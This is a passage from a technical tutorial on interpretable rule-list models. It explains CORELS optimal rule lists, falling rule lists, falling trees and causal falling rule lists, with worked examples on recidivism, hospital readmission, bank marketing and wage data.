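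Suppose there are 1,000 people and λ = 0.01. The best list so far has 3 rules and makes 320 errors, so its score is 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. CORELS then reaches a pair of opening rules that misclassifies 340 of the people it covers. Later rules apply only to people the first two don't cover, so they can't correct these errors. Every list that starts with this pair scores at least 0.34 + 0.02 = 0.36, which is worse than 0.35, so CORELS drops them all. With 1,000 candidate conditions, that removes about 990 million five-rule lists in one step.

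Several other bounds let it drop more lists:

- **Looking one rule ahead.** A two-rule opening with 325 errors scores at least 0.345, which could still beat 0.35. But a third rule would raise this to at least 0.355, so CORELS can drop every longer list that starts this way.
- **Minimum support.** Every rule in the best list must classify at least 10 of the 1,000 people correctly. If it got fewer right, deleting it would add fewer than 10 errors and save 0.01. The mining step can therefore discard conditions with support below λ without losing the best list.
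- **Order.** Two openings that contain the same conditions in a different order cover the same people and leave the same people for later rules. CORELS keeps only the order with the fewest errors.
- **Identical people.** If 30 people have identical features, and 12 of them had one outcome and 18 the other, any list gets at least 12 wrong. CORELS adds such unavoidable errors among people the opening doesn't cover.

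On the Broward County records, CORELS needed about a minute on average. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every Broward list of up to ten rules, with 122 candidate conditions, would take 21 million years. Which bound matters most depends on the data. Without the bound for people with identical features, CORELS ran out of memory on the Broward records after more than two hours. On records of New York police stops, removing the order bound had the largest effect.

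### The three-rule list

Written out in order, the CORELS list for Broward County mentioned earlier is as follows, where "yes" means that the person faces a new criminal charge within two years:

1. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
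4. Otherwise, predict no.

The list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the same people. All three rules make the same prediction, so their order makes no difference, unlike in most rule lists.

The list also oddly gives a woman with three prior offences a "no" at age 20 but a "yes" at 21. One possible reason is that few women under 21 have such a record. Angelino and colleagues used λ = 0.005 and about 6,200 training cases, so a rule had to prevent more than 31 errors to be worth adding. A court may find that a poor reason to treat the younger woman differently, but it can at least see and discuss the difference.

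### What the certificate proves

When CORELS finishes, it gives a certificate of optimality, which proves that no rule list made from the same candidate conditions has a lower score on the same training data at the same λ. An analyst can use the certificate to measure how much worse a greedy list scores than the best one, or to show that no list of this kind is accurate enough on the training data.

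The certificate doesn't cover new people, since the best list on the training data may not be the best on next year's defendants. Different bins, or conditions with three features, might also give a better list, and a different kind of model might do better too. In tests limited to depth five, Heile and colleagues found that on three data sets no rule list came within 10% of the score of a greedily built tree. On those data sets, the tree would have done better even than a rule list correctly certified as the best.

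Proving that a rule list is optimal usually takes much longer than finding it. On data from 29,595 police stops, with λ = 0.01, CORELS found the best list for predicting whether officers would find a weapon in about 0.008 seconds, but needed 70 seconds to prove that no other list was better. An analyst who stops the search early probably has a good list, and the bounds still limit how much better any other list could be.

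### Signs of an unreliable list

One warning sign is a list that changes when the training sample changes. Yang and colleagues learned lists from ten overlapping samples, drawn from 7,043 telephone customers, to predict who would leave the company. Any two samples shared eight-ninths of their customers. All three lists they print give first-year customers with fibre-optic internet a 70% chance of leaving, but the rule comes third in one list, second in another and fourth in the other. The last line, for everyone else, gives a 22% chance in two of the lists and 3.4% in the other, where "everyone else" is a different group because earlier rules in that list already covered customers on monthly contracts.

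Such changes don't always make a list inaccurate. For tic-tac-toe, one sample gave a list of the eight ways that X can win and another gave a list of the eight ways that O can win, and both lists were almost perfectly accurate. But someone who treats the rules as facts about the world could draw different conclusions from each list.

A larger penalty λ for each rule can make lists more stable. At λ = 0.005, Angelino and colleagues found nearly the same Broward rules in all ten samples. Seven samples gave three rules, with ages 21 to 22 in place of 21 to 23, and the other three added a rule for ages 23 to 25. When they allowed only age and prior offences as features, all ten samples gave the same list. On the police stops, reducing λ to 0.0025 produced lists of six to ten rules, and they generally found less consistency at smaller values of λ.

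A rule with very low support is another warning sign. If a rule covers 12 people and 9 return to hospital, the observed rate is 75%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%. Setting a minimum support at the mining stage may not prevent this, because a condition can hold for 10% of all patients but apply to only a handful of those not covered by earlier rules. The analyst needs to check how many people each rule covers at its place in the list.

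Readers can also mistake the risk in a later rule for the risk of everyone who meets that rule's condition. The stroke list gives a 4.6% risk to patients aged 70 or younger, but only if none of the first five rules applies. Suppose those rules cover 200 of 1,000 patients in this age group, and those 200 have a 40% risk. The risk for the whole group is then 11.7%, more than twice the figure in the list. Printing both rates beside each rule would help prevent this mistake.

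### Larger problems and newer methods

Running times depend heavily on the number of candidate conditions and on λ. These examples ran on different computers, so their times are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Data | Candidate conditions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian rule lists (Letham and colleagues) | 12,586 patients | about 2,200 | 21 minutes |
| Faster Bayesian search (Yang and colleagues) | 1 million census records | about 1,000 | 45 minutes |
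| Faster Bayesian search (Yang and colleagues) | 50,000 census records | 50,000 | 2.5 hours |
| CORELS, λ = 0.01 (Angelino and colleagues) | 29,595 police stops | 46 | 70 seconds |
| CORELS, λ = 0.0025 (Angelino and colleagues) | 29,595 police stops | 46 | 27 minutes |

For larger data sets, an analyst can settle for a nearly optimal rule list. In *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, Pellegrina (2024) runs the search on a random sample of cases and proves that the resulting list is almost as accurate as the best one if a highly accurate list exists. The method was up to 100 times faster than exact methods on large data sets.

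Other researchers have made exact searches more efficient. *RS-ORT* (2025) learns optimal trees that predict numbers. Its search branches only on the structure of the tree, such as which feature each split uses, so adding cases doesn't add quantities to branch on. *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification* (2026) finds one optimal pattern at a time but still scales poorly to large data sets.

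Some newer methods also avoid mining conditions in advance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes one from 2025 that creates rules as it goes, choosing each to improve on the current set. Finding the best new rule exactly is too hard at scale, so the method uses a quick search based on decision trees. The result is a weighted sum of rules, which is harder to work through by hand than a list.

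Gradient-based methods address the problem of bins more directly. They adjust a model in many small steps, which requires smooth functions, but a rule such as "over 60" switches abruptly from no to yes. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025) replaces the switch with

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − b)/τ)),

where b is the cut point, s sets the direction and steepness, and τ is a "temperature" that falls during training. With b = 60 and s = 1, a person aged 62 counts as 0.60 of a "yes" when τ is 5 and as 0.98 when τ is 0.5. Training adjusts b along with the rest of the model, and the finished model uses an ordinary yes/no cut. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a popular alternative, the straight-through estimator, which keeps the abrupt switch when making predictions but uses a smooth substitute to work out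 each adjustment. These methods can choose their own cut points, but they don't provide a certificate.

Better searches may not improve accuracy much. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) points out that when researchers can compute the optimum, greedy results are often optimal or close to it, and predicts that it will be hard for new search methods to beat greedy ones consistently. An analyst can therefore reasonably start with a greedy list. If the problem is small enough for CORELS, its certificate shows whether that list can be improved.

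## Falling rule lists: putting the highest risk first

A hospital that can phone only some of its discharged patients will want to start with those most likely to return. An ordinary rule list makes them hard to pick out, because the riskiest group can be on any line. In Letham and colleagues' stroke list, for example, the risk rises twice as you read down the list. A decision tree can be worse, since high-risk patients may be spread across several distant branches. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a review of readable models, notes that trees take extra mental effort to use because their risks follow no order.

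Wang and Rudin (2015), in *Falling Rule Lists*, proposed a rule list whose predicted probabilities never rise from one rule to the next, so the top rule describes the patients at highest risk. Doctors often work in this order, checking for signs of the most serious conditions first. A doctor who cares only about the highest-risk patients can read just the top few rules. Hospitals already use simple scoring tools for such purposes, but medical experts designed most of them by hand. Wang and Rudin wanted to learn equally simple models from data.

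Sorting the lines of a finished rule list by risk is not enough to make it a falling rule list. Moving a rule changes which patients it covers, and therefore its risk, and the last line can't move because it has no condition. Wang and Rudin tried sorting rules from an older method, nFOIL, by their observed risk. On hospital readmissions, the sorted rules had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.80 for a falling rule list. Part of the gap may reflect the choice of rules, since nFOIL supplied 7 and 103 were available for the falling rule list.

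### A model that can only fall

Take a list with L rules, plus a last line for everyone else. For a patient x, let z(x) be the number of the first rule whose condition x meets, or L + 1 if x meets none. Each line l has a risk score rₗ, and the predicted probability is

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r)), where r is the score of line z(x).

The list is falling if r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ rₗ₊₁ all the way down. A search that adjusted each score freely would often break this order, so Wang and Rudin build the scores out of factors that can't break it. Let vₗ = e^(rₗ), which is the odds of the outcome on line l. The last line has odds K, and every other line has odds

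vₗ = K × γₗ × γₗ₊₁ × … × γ_L, with K > 0 and every γ at least 1.

Each line's odds equal the odds of the line below multiplied by a number that is at least 1, so they can never be lower than the odds below. Suppose a list has three rules, with K = 0.1, γ₃ = 2, γ₂ = 1.5 and γ₁ = 3. From the bottom up, the odds are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, which correspond to probabilities of 9%, 17%, 23% and 47%.

Like Letham and colleagues' method, this one is Bayesian. Its prior corresponds to building a list at random:

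1. Draw the number of rules from a Poisson distribution whose mean, λ, is the length the analyst would like.
2. Draw that many different conditions from the mined candidates, either with equal chances or with weights that the analyst sets.
3. Draw each γ from a gamma distribution cut off below 1.
4. Draw K from a gamma distribution.

Wang and Rudin used λ = 8, which makes a list of length 8 about 2.4 times as probable as one of length 4 and about 31 times as probable as one of length 16. An analyst can also choose the distributions of the γs to encourage large gaps in risk at particular places in the list.

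To find the most probable list given the data, Wang and Rudin use simulated annealing. The algorithm starts from some list and, at each step, picks one of four moves at random:

- swap two rules;
- replace a rule with an unused condition;
- add an unused condition at a random position;
- remove a rule.

The search then works out the best K and γs for the new list. Like Letham and colleagues' search, it sometimes accepts a list that is less probable than the current one. It does so with probability q^(1/T), where q is the new list's probability divided by the current one's and T is a "temperature". At T = 1, it accepts a list half as probable as the current one 50% of the time, and at T = 0.25, only 6% of the time. Annealing normally lowers T gradually, so that the search explores widely at first and then settles. On the real data sets, Wang and Rudin kept T at 1 for 5,000 steps, which took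 less than two minutes.

They also tested the search on simulated data. They drew five-rule lists at random from 100 conditions, generated outcomes from each list, and counted the edits needed to turn the algorithm's list into the true one. The average number of edits fell as the number of cases grew. This tested the search under ideal conditions, since real outcomes may not follow a short falling list.

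### The readmission list

Wang and Rudin's main application was predicting which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. They used preliminary data from a large US hospital on 7,944 patients with no history of readmission. The data had 33 features, including notes such as "feels unsafe" and "difficult behavior". The algorithm produced the list below. The counts of readmissions and the cumulative shares are calculated from the list's printed risks and supports.

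| Line | Condition | Risk | Patients | Readmissions (about) | Share of patients so far | Share of readmissions so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bed sores and missed appointments | 33.25% | 770 | 256 | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | Needs palliative care and is confined to bed | 28.42% | 278 | 79 | 13% | 45% |
| 3 | Frail, neglected or malnourished, and missed appointments | 24.63% | 337 | 83 | 17% | 56% |
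| 4 | Bed sores | 19.81% | 308 | 61 | 21% | 64% |
| 5 | Suicidal or violent thoughts and missed appointments | 18.21% | 291 | 53 | 25% | 71% |
| 6 | Confined to bed | 13.84% | 477 | 66 | 31% | 80% |
| 7 | Missed appointments | 6.00% | 1,127 | 68 | 45% | 89% |
| 8 | Mood problems | 4.45% | 1,325 | 59 | 62% | 96% |
| 9 | Everyone else | 0.88% | 3,031 | 27 | 100% | 100% |

The top three rules cover 1,385 patients, who make up 17% of the total but account for about 56% of the readmissions. A hospital with enough staff to follow up about 1,400 patients could use these three rules and would need to record only five facts about each patient. If it could follow up only 300, the list would be less helpful, because it gives all 770 patients under the first rule the same risk.

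These shares come from the patients used to learn the list, so they may be somewhat lower for new patients. The drop is probably small, because the counts in the table imply an AUROC of about 0.82 on the training patients, and lists that Wang and Rudin learned the same way averaged 0.80 on held-out patients.

### How accurate the lists were

The next table gives the average AUROC in five-fold cross-validation on the readmission data and four public data sets.

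| Data | Falling rule list | Random forest | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | CART tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmissions | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Spam email | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Mammography | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Breast cancer | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Car evaluation | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

The falling rule list roughly matched the random forest on readmissions and mammography. It scored 0.03 lower on breast cancer and cars, and 0.06 lower on spam. Spam is hard for a falling rule list because many words each carry a little evidence, and a list of about eight rules can use only a few of them.

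Wang and Rudin report tuning only the support vector machine and logistic regression. A tuned forest might have done better, and CART's 0.52, barely above guessing, is weak evidence against trees. Logistic regression was the best or joint best method on four of the five data sets, so on these data the falling list's main competitor was a weighted sum of features, not a black box. A computer can rank patients by such a sum more finely than a nine-line list can. The list's advantages are that staff can apply it without a computer and that it describes the highest-risk patients in words.

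### Giving missed cases more weight

In some decisions, one kind of mistake costs much more than the other. A bank that phones a client who isn't interested wastes a few minutes, but if it fails to phone one who would have opened an account, it loses revenue. Chen and Rudin (2018), in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, built this difference into the search. For n training cases, their algorithm looks for the falling list with the lowest value of

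(w × missed positives + false alarms) / n + C × number of rules,

where w is the cost of a missed positive relative to a false alarm and C is the penalty for each rule. Each line's probability must equal the share of positives observed among the cases it covers.

To count mistakes, the algorithm needs a threshold above which the list predicts "yes". Suppose a line covers m cases, of which a share p are positive. Predicting "yes" produces (1 − p)m false alarms. Predicting "no" misses pm positives, and each counts as w mistakes, for a total of wpm. "Yes" gives the smaller total when 1 − p < wp, which means p > 1/(1 + w). The threshold is 50% at w = 1 and 12.5% at w = 7. Chen and Rudin prove that in the best list, every rule before the last line has a share of positives above this threshold.

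The algorithm builds thousands of lists from the top down and keeps the best one. It chooses each rule at random from the eligible candidates, favouring those that have a high share of positives or cover many of the remaining positives. An eligible candidate has a share of positives above the threshold but no higher than the previous rule's, and passes two further tests.

The feasibility test checks whether the list can still be completed. Among the cases that no rule covers yet, the share of positives must be no higher than in the latest rule. If it were higher, at least one later line would also have a higher share than the latest rule, because the later lines can't all be below their own average. If the list passes the test, the algorithm can always finish it by adding the last line immediately.

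The other test uses a prefix bound, a limit on how good any list with the same opening rules can be. CORELS uses the same idea for ordinary rule lists, but the falling order allows a different bound. Let α be the share of positives in the latest rule, and let P and N be the numbers of positives and negatives not yet covered. The bound is the cost of the opening so far, plus the smallest of three amounts:

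- (1/α − 1)P/n + C, the cost of one more rule that catches every remaining positive at the highest share allowed;
- wP/n, the cost of stopping and predicting "no" for everyone left;
- N/n, the cost of stopping and predicting "yes" for everyone left.

If the bound is no better than the best complete list so far, the algorithm rejects the candidate.

### The bank list and its bounds

Chen and Rudin applied the method to 45,211 clients whom a bank had phoned about a term deposit. Of these, 5,289 subscribed. With w = 7 and C = 0.000001, the algorithm chose six rules from 276 candidates.

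| Rule | Share who subscribed | Subscribed | Did not | Bound after this rule (ignoring C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribed in the previous campaign, no credit in default | 65% | 978 | 531 | 0.064 |
| Aged 60 to 99, no credit in default | 28% | 434 | 1,113 | 0.256 |
| Aged 17 to 29, no housing loan | 25% | 504 | 1,539 | 0.298 |
| At least two contacts before this campaign, no housing loan | 23% | 242 | 794 | 0.315 |
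| One contact in this campaign, no housing loan | 14% | 658 | 4,092 | 0.519 |
| At least two contacts before this campaign, university education | 13% | 108 | 707 | 0.537 |
| Everyone else | 7% | 2,365 | 31,146 | – |

The first rule causes 531 false alarms, which add 531/45,211 = 0.0117 to the objective, and the rule itself adds C. It leaves 4,311 subscribers uncovered. No later rule can have a higher share of subscribers than the first rule's 978 in 1,509, so catching all 4,311 would bring at least 4,311 × 531/978 = 2,341 more false alarms. These would add 0.0518, plus C for the extra rule. Stopping after the first rule would add far more, either 0.667 for predicting "no" for everyone left or 0.871 for predicting "yes". The bound for the first rule is therefore 0.0117 + 0.0518 + 2C, or about 0.0635 + 2C.

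The finished list has an objective value of 0.560 + 6C, nearly nine times the bound. The bound is so loose because it assumes a single rule could find every remaining subscriber at a 65% success rate, and no such rule exists. It becomes much tighter as the shares fall, since a low share in one rule limits the shares in all later ones. After the fifth rule, the bound is 0.519, close to the final value. In all but a few early rounds, the algorithm had to consider fewer than 60 of the 276 candidates at any position.

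Chen and Rudin compared their lists with random forests, boosted trees and several kinds of single tree, using ten values of w from 1 to 19. The methods' curves of true positives against false positives were close together. Chen and Rudin's search also tended to reach a low weighted error faster than Wang and Rudin's. They acknowledge that this comparison favours their method, because Wang and Rudin's doesn't try to minimise weighted error.

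The objective doesn't reward separating the riskiest people from others for whom the list also predicts "yes". At w = 7, all six rules in the bank list predict "yes", so merging them into one large rule would leave the weighted error unchanged, even though it would combine the 65% group with the 14% group. When Chen and Rudin raised C to 0.1, the algorithm returned a single rule, which covers clients with no housing loan whom the bank had called on a mobile phone. Of these, 20% subscribed, against 8% of everyone else. This is a valid falling list, but the clients with a 65% chance no longer have their own rule. The falling constraint orders the groups in a list but doesn't ensure that the list includes the riskiest group that could be identified from the data.

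### When strict order forbids a list

Chen and Rudin give a small example in which their method fails. Of 19 cases, 14 are positive, and every candidate condition covers 8 positive and 3 negative cases. A rule with any of these conditions has a positive share of 8/11, or 72.7%, while 6 of the 8 remaining cases are positive, or 75%. Because the remaining cases have the higher share, the feasibility test rejects every candidate. The only falling list left is a single line that gives everyone a probability of 14/19, or 73.7%.

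The difference between 72.7% and 75% is probably due to chance. If one of those six positive cases had been negative, the second share would be 62.5% and the list would qualify. Excluding this list loses little, because separating 73% from 75% is hardly useful. But in a longer list, an equally trivial rise, such as the stroke list's from 15.8% to 16.0%, could exclude a useful model.

Part of the problem is the choice of candidate conditions. If the mined conditions also included the opposite of the one in the example, the algorithm could put it first, and the list would fall from 75% to 72.7%. The problem also arises because Chen and Rudin require each printed probability to equal the observed share. Wang and Rudin's model estimates the probabilities instead, so in the 19-case example it could set γ to 1 and give both groups a probability of about 74%.

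### Softly falling rule lists

Chen and Rudin's own solution is to allow rises but penalise them. Their "softly falling" method adds to the objective

C₁ × the sum, over all lines, of how far each line's observed share exceeds the lowest share above it.

In the 19-case example the excess is 0.023, so with C₁ = 0.5 the penalty is about 0.011. After the search, the algorithm makes the list fall by printing on each line the lowest observed share up to that point. Both lines in the example would show 72.7%.

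That adjustment is harmless when the rise is small, but a low C₁ allows large rises. At C₁ = 0.05, the second line of the bank list covers 24,660 clients with a housing loan, of whom 7% subscribed, so no later line can show more than 7%. The fourth line covers 10,888 clients, of whom 18% subscribed, but the list gives their probability of subscribing as 7%. Anyone using the list to plan calls would expect about 750 subscribers in this group, but there were 1,927.

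The adjustment also changes decisions. At w = 7 the threshold is 12.5%, so printing 7% instead of 18% changes the prediction for all 10,888 clients from "yes" to "no". The weighted error rises from 0.579, the figure the search used, to 0.679. The strict list had a lower weighted error than either, at 0.560.

With C₁ = 0.5, all the printed probabilities in the bank list match the observed shares, but its weighted error of 0.586 is still worse than the strict list's. The soft method could have chosen the strict list without penalty, so its random search must have missed a better answer. An analyst who uses a softly falling list should also run the strict method, and print the observed share beside each adjusted probability, as Chen and Rudin do in their supplementary tables.

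### Reading only part of the list

The falling order lets people put an upper or lower limit on a patient's predicted risk from only part of the list, which an ordinary rule list doesn't allow. If a nurse checks the top three readmission rules and none applies, the patient's predicted risk is at most 19.81%, the figure on line 4. If the nurse knows only that the patient missed appointments, line 7 applies unless an earlier, higher-risk line does, so the predicted risk is at least the 6.00% on line 7.

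But that minimum can be far below the true risk. The four rules that mention missed appointments cover 2,525 patients, about 18% of whom were readmitted, so a nurse who reads line 7 on its own sees only a third of the true risk. The later lines of the stroke list have a similar problem. Because the rules are in falling order of risk, this kind of mistake is always an underestimate, which in medicine may be more dangerous than an overestimate.

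This is an instance of a general objection to rule lists, that nobody can understand a rule without keeping all the earlier ones in mind. *No silver bullet* goes further and argues that even the rule that applies may be a poor explanation of a prediction. It gives a list with five yes/no features, here called A to E:

1. If neither A nor B holds, predict 0.
2. Otherwise, if A and B hold but C does not, predict 1.
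3. Otherwise, if all five hold, predict 1.
4. Otherwise, if A and B hold but D does not, predict 1.
5. Otherwise, if A and B hold but E does not, predict 1.
6. Otherwise, predict 0.

If A and B hold, the prediction is 1 whatever the values of C, D and E, but a reader has to compare rules 2 to 5 to see this. Rule 3 applies to a case with all five features, so a reader who looks only at that rule might wrongly conclude that all five mattered.

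The objection is strongest for long lists. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites psychological studies in which people quickly understood rule lists, at least when the lists had few conditions. Falling lists also tend to need the fewest checks for the people who matter most, since someone on the first line has no earlier rules to consider. Readers interested in the lower lines have more rules to check, so a hospital that wants to find its safest patients, perhaps to send them home early, would do better to learn a separate list that puts the lowest risk first.

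Another response is to give up the order. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) describes an algorithm that learns an unordered set of rules, adding one at a time until its score stops improving. An "else" rule covers everyone the other rules don't. People can then read each rule separately, but they lose the falling list's guarantee that they can stop early.

There is little direct evidence that the falling order helps people make decisions. Wang and Rudin cite research in which medical experts were more willing to use models whose predictions moved in one direction as a feature increased. That constraint differs from a falling order, because a falling list can give the highest risks to both the old and the young, as the bank list nearly does. Wang and Rudin tested their lists on stored records, as did Chen and Rudin, and neither pair measured whether doctors or bank staff made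 better or faster decisions with them.

### Falling trees

Later researchers have extended the falling order beyond lists that rank people by risk. *Interpretability and Explainability* describes causal falling rule lists, which rank people by treatment effect. Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026), in *Falling Trees*, apply the order to decision trees. They know of only two earlier algorithms for learning falling rule lists, Wang and Rudin's and Chen and Rudin's. Neither is guaranteed to find the best list, and both rely on conditions mined in advance. Each returns one model per run, so experts who dislike that model have to wait for another.

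In a falling tree, whenever one branch ends and the other continues, the risk where the first branch ends must be at least as high as at every endpoint of the other. If both branches continue, neither has to have the higher risk, so high-risk people can again be in different parts of the tree. To limit this, the GRAVITree algorithm adds a penalty μ for every point where both branches continue. At μ = 1, it produces only falling rule lists, with one feature on each line. GRAVITree returns the whole Rashomon set of near-best models, so experts can choose among them.

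Babbar and colleagues compared trees (μ = 0.01, which allows some branching) with lists (μ = 1) on 21 data sets. The trees had a lower average test error on 18, the lists on two, and they tied on one. The gap was small on the COMPAS data (33.1% for trees against 34.9% for lists) but large for heart disease (19.0% against 27.2%). Lists with two features per rule, like those in the earlier papers, would probably close some of the gap. The lists usually needed fewer questions to classify a positive case, with an average of 1.9 for heart disease against 3.5 for the trees.

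The falling constraint can also make trees less accurate. Ordinary sparse trees had about the same error as falling trees on the COMPAS data, but lower error on spam (10.2% against 12.6%) and on identifying poisonous mushrooms (0.7% against 3.0%). However, falling trees often, though not always, missed fewer positive cases or found them with fewer questions.

In a case study, Babbar and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care. Their best falling tree with two branching points was 71% accurate on test cases, and their best falling list 66%. A boosted-tree black box reached 73% on the same yes/no features and 78% on the original measurements. Of the 7-point gap between the tree and the best black box, 5 points therefore came from cutting numbers into bins and 2 from using a readable model.

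The risks printed in these trees also need correcting before anyone uses the trees at a bedside. Only 10.4% of the patients in the original data died, but the researchers removed survivors until deaths made up half of the cases. A group with a printed risk of 50% would have a risk of about 10% in the original data, and one with a printed risk of 80% would have a risk of about 32%. The correction doesn't change the order of the groups, so doctors can still use the tree to see whom to treat first.

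## Causal falling rule lists: putting the largest treatment effect first

A falling rule list shows a hospital which patients are most likely to be readmitted, but not which of them a phone call would help. Some high-risk patients are so ill that they will return whatever the hospital does. Suppose a call lowers the chance of readmission from 40% to 38% for each of 100 frail patients, and from 20% to 10% for each of 100 patients who are confused about their medicines. Calling the frail patients prevents about 2 readmissions, while calling the confused patients prevents about 10. Ranking by benefit would therefore put the confused patients first, even though their risk is lower.

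Ranking people by risk and ranking them by treatment effect give the same order if a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. A cut of a quarter removes 10 percentage points from a risk of 40% but 5 from a risk of 20%. The rankings can differ when some people respond better than others. *The High-benefit Approach* discusses a large randomised trial in which intensive treatment of blood pressure reduced cardiovascular risk by 25%. Doctors who follow the usual high-risk approach would treat people whose systolic pressure is at least 130. But an analysis of the trial found that the benefit to Black participants varied with whether they lived alone, which is not part of a blood pressure threshold.

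In *Causal Falling Rule Lists*, Wang and Rudin (2015) adapted their rule lists to sort people into groups whose estimated treatment effects decrease from the top of the list to the bottom. In their invented example, a drug raises good cholesterol by 20 units in people under 60, by 15 units in older people who exercise regularly, and by 2 units in everyone else.

### Potential outcomes

Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what would happen with the treatment, and Y(0), what would happen without it. The person's treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each person either gets the treatment or doesn't. Researchers therefore estimate averages, such as

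τ(x) = the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people with features x.

This is the conditional average treatment effect. A causal falling rule list approximates it with a single number for each group.

These models are harder to test than risk models because the effect of treatment on an individual can't be observed. Hospital records show which patients returned, but not how a call affected any of them, so the estimates can't be compared with the true individual effects.

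In a randomised trial, the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people is a fair estimate of the average effect. In other data it can be badly wrong. Suppose a nurse's phone call lowers the risk of readmission from 40% to 30% for severely ill patients and from 10% to 5% for mildly ill ones. Nurses phone 80 of 100 severely ill patients and 20 of 100 mildly ill ones. Of the 100 patients they phone, 25 are readmitted (24 severe, 1 mild). Of the 100 they don't phone, 16 are readmitted (8 of each). The calls seem to increase readmissions by 9 percentage points, although they help both kinds of patient.

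An analyst can compare phoned and unphoned patients who were equally ill only if the hospital recorded severity. Otherwise, no analysis of its records can remove the bias. Wang and Rudin therefore assume ignorability, meaning that among people with the same recorded features, who gets the treatment is unrelated to their potential outcomes. In other words, no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome. Random assignment guarantees this, but in other studies nobody can confirm it from the data.

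### One regression and one effect per group

As in any rule list, the first rule that applies to a person determines the group. Within group l, the model is

Y(0) = Bₗ · x + noise,
Y(1) = Dₗ + Bₗ · x + noise.

The term Bₗ · x predicts the outcome without treatment as a weighted sum of the person's features. Dₗ is the treatment effect, which is the same for everyone in the group. If the weighted sum is 9 and the treatment effect is 2, the model predicts an outcome of 9 without treatment and 11 with it. The weighted sum adjusts for recorded differences between treated and untreated people, such as severity in the hospital example.

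The effects must fall down the list, so Wang and Rudin build them from increments:

Dₗ = δₗ + δₗ₊₁ + … + δ_L, where every δ except the last must be positive.

In the cholesterol example, δ₃ is 2, δ₂ is 13 and δ₁ is 5, which gives effects of 2, 15 and 20 from the bottom up. The last increment may be negative, so the list can include people whom the treatment harms. (One formula in the paper prints the inequality between neighbouring effects the wrong way round, but the effects fall in its definitions and results.)

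Each group has its own weights, but the model assumes that most of them vary around a common average. Data from larger groups can then help estimate how, say, age affects the outcome in a small group. The exception is the constant term in each regression, which sets the group's baseline. Wang and Rudin let each group have an independent baseline because, if the common average pulled it too high, the estimated treatment effect would be too low.

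### Scoring and searching

Wang and Rudin score a list by its evidence, which is the probability that the list gives to the observed outcomes, averaged over all the values its parameters might take:

p(data | list) = ∫ p(data | θ, list) p(θ | list) dθ,

where θ stands for all the effects, weights and noise levels. A longer list has more parameters and can fit more patterns, but it also spreads its probability over more possible data sets. An extra rule therefore raises the evidence only if it improves the fit enough. Because of this built-in penalty, the analyst doesn't need cross-validation to choose the length of the list.

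The integral is too hard to calculate directly, so the algorithm uses a variational approximation. It replaces the true distribution of the parameters given the data with a simpler distribution q, which treats several blocks of parameters as independent. For any q,

log p(data | list) = bound(q) + gap(q),

and the gap is never negative. The algorithm adjusts one block of q at a time until the bound stops rising, then uses the bound as the list's score. The gap can be larger for some lists than for others, so the list with the highest bound may not have the highest evidence.

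To search for a good list, the algorithm uses simulated annealing with the same four moves as for ordinary falling rule lists.

Wang and Rudin tested the search on simulated data. They generated 100 candidate rules, each of which applied to a quarter of people on average, and built true lists from five random rules and a last line for everyone else. They repeated this 20 times for each sample size. The average number of edits needed to turn the algorithm's list into the true one fell as the sample grew. The simulation favoured the method because the outcomes followed the model exactly and a coin flip decided who got the treatment. It therefore showed that the search can find a list, but not that the regressions can correct for biased treatment decisions.

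### The wage study

Wang and Rudin applied causal falling rule lists to a 1995 US census survey of 7,548 employed people. They treated being male as the treatment and hourly wage as the outcome. The most common wage was about $8, and few people earned more than $25. They converted 15 features, such as industry, education and marital status, into yes/no features and mined 561 candidate rules with at most two features each and a support of at least 5%. The search started from a random list of three rules and ran for 5,000 steps.

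The next table shows the resulting list with three estimates of the effect for each group. The "falling" estimates come from the causal falling rule list. The "matching" estimates compare men and women in the group who have similar propensity scores, which are their predicted chances of being male given their other features. The "unconstrained" estimates come from the same model as the "falling" ones, but without the requirement that effects decrease down the list.

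| Line | Condition | People | Falling | Matching | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional specialty (such as law or engineering) and white | 579 | $5.49 | $4.01 | $4.39 |
| 2 | Factory work and not in a union | 531 | $3.93 | $2.14 | $2.13 |
| 3 | Sales work and not the householder | 492 | $2.32 | $1.07 | $1.38 |
| 4 | Trade industry and not the householder | 649 | $2.08 | $0.40 | $1.21 |
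| 5 | Not a government employee and no college education | 3,939 | $1.86 | $2.73 | $1.12 |
| 6 | Education industry | 255 | $1.11 | $1.36 | $0.76 |
| 7 | Everyone else | 1,103 | $0.55 | $0.75 | $0.42 |

The list is easy to read, and parts of it are plausible. Wang and Rudin point out that in the second rule, the gap among factory workers is large only outside unions, and that the fifth rule suggests a smaller gap in government jobs.

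The matching estimates fall from $4.01 to $0.40 over the first four groups, then rise to $2.73 in the fifth. The falling rule list's estimates are higher than the matching ones in the top four groups and lower in the other three, although Wang and Rudin describe their effects as inflated compared with matching. Weighted by group size, the two averages are almost equal, at $2.12 and $2.14. That agreement may be a coincidence, since the unconstrained version of the same model averages only $1.35.

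### What the forced order costs

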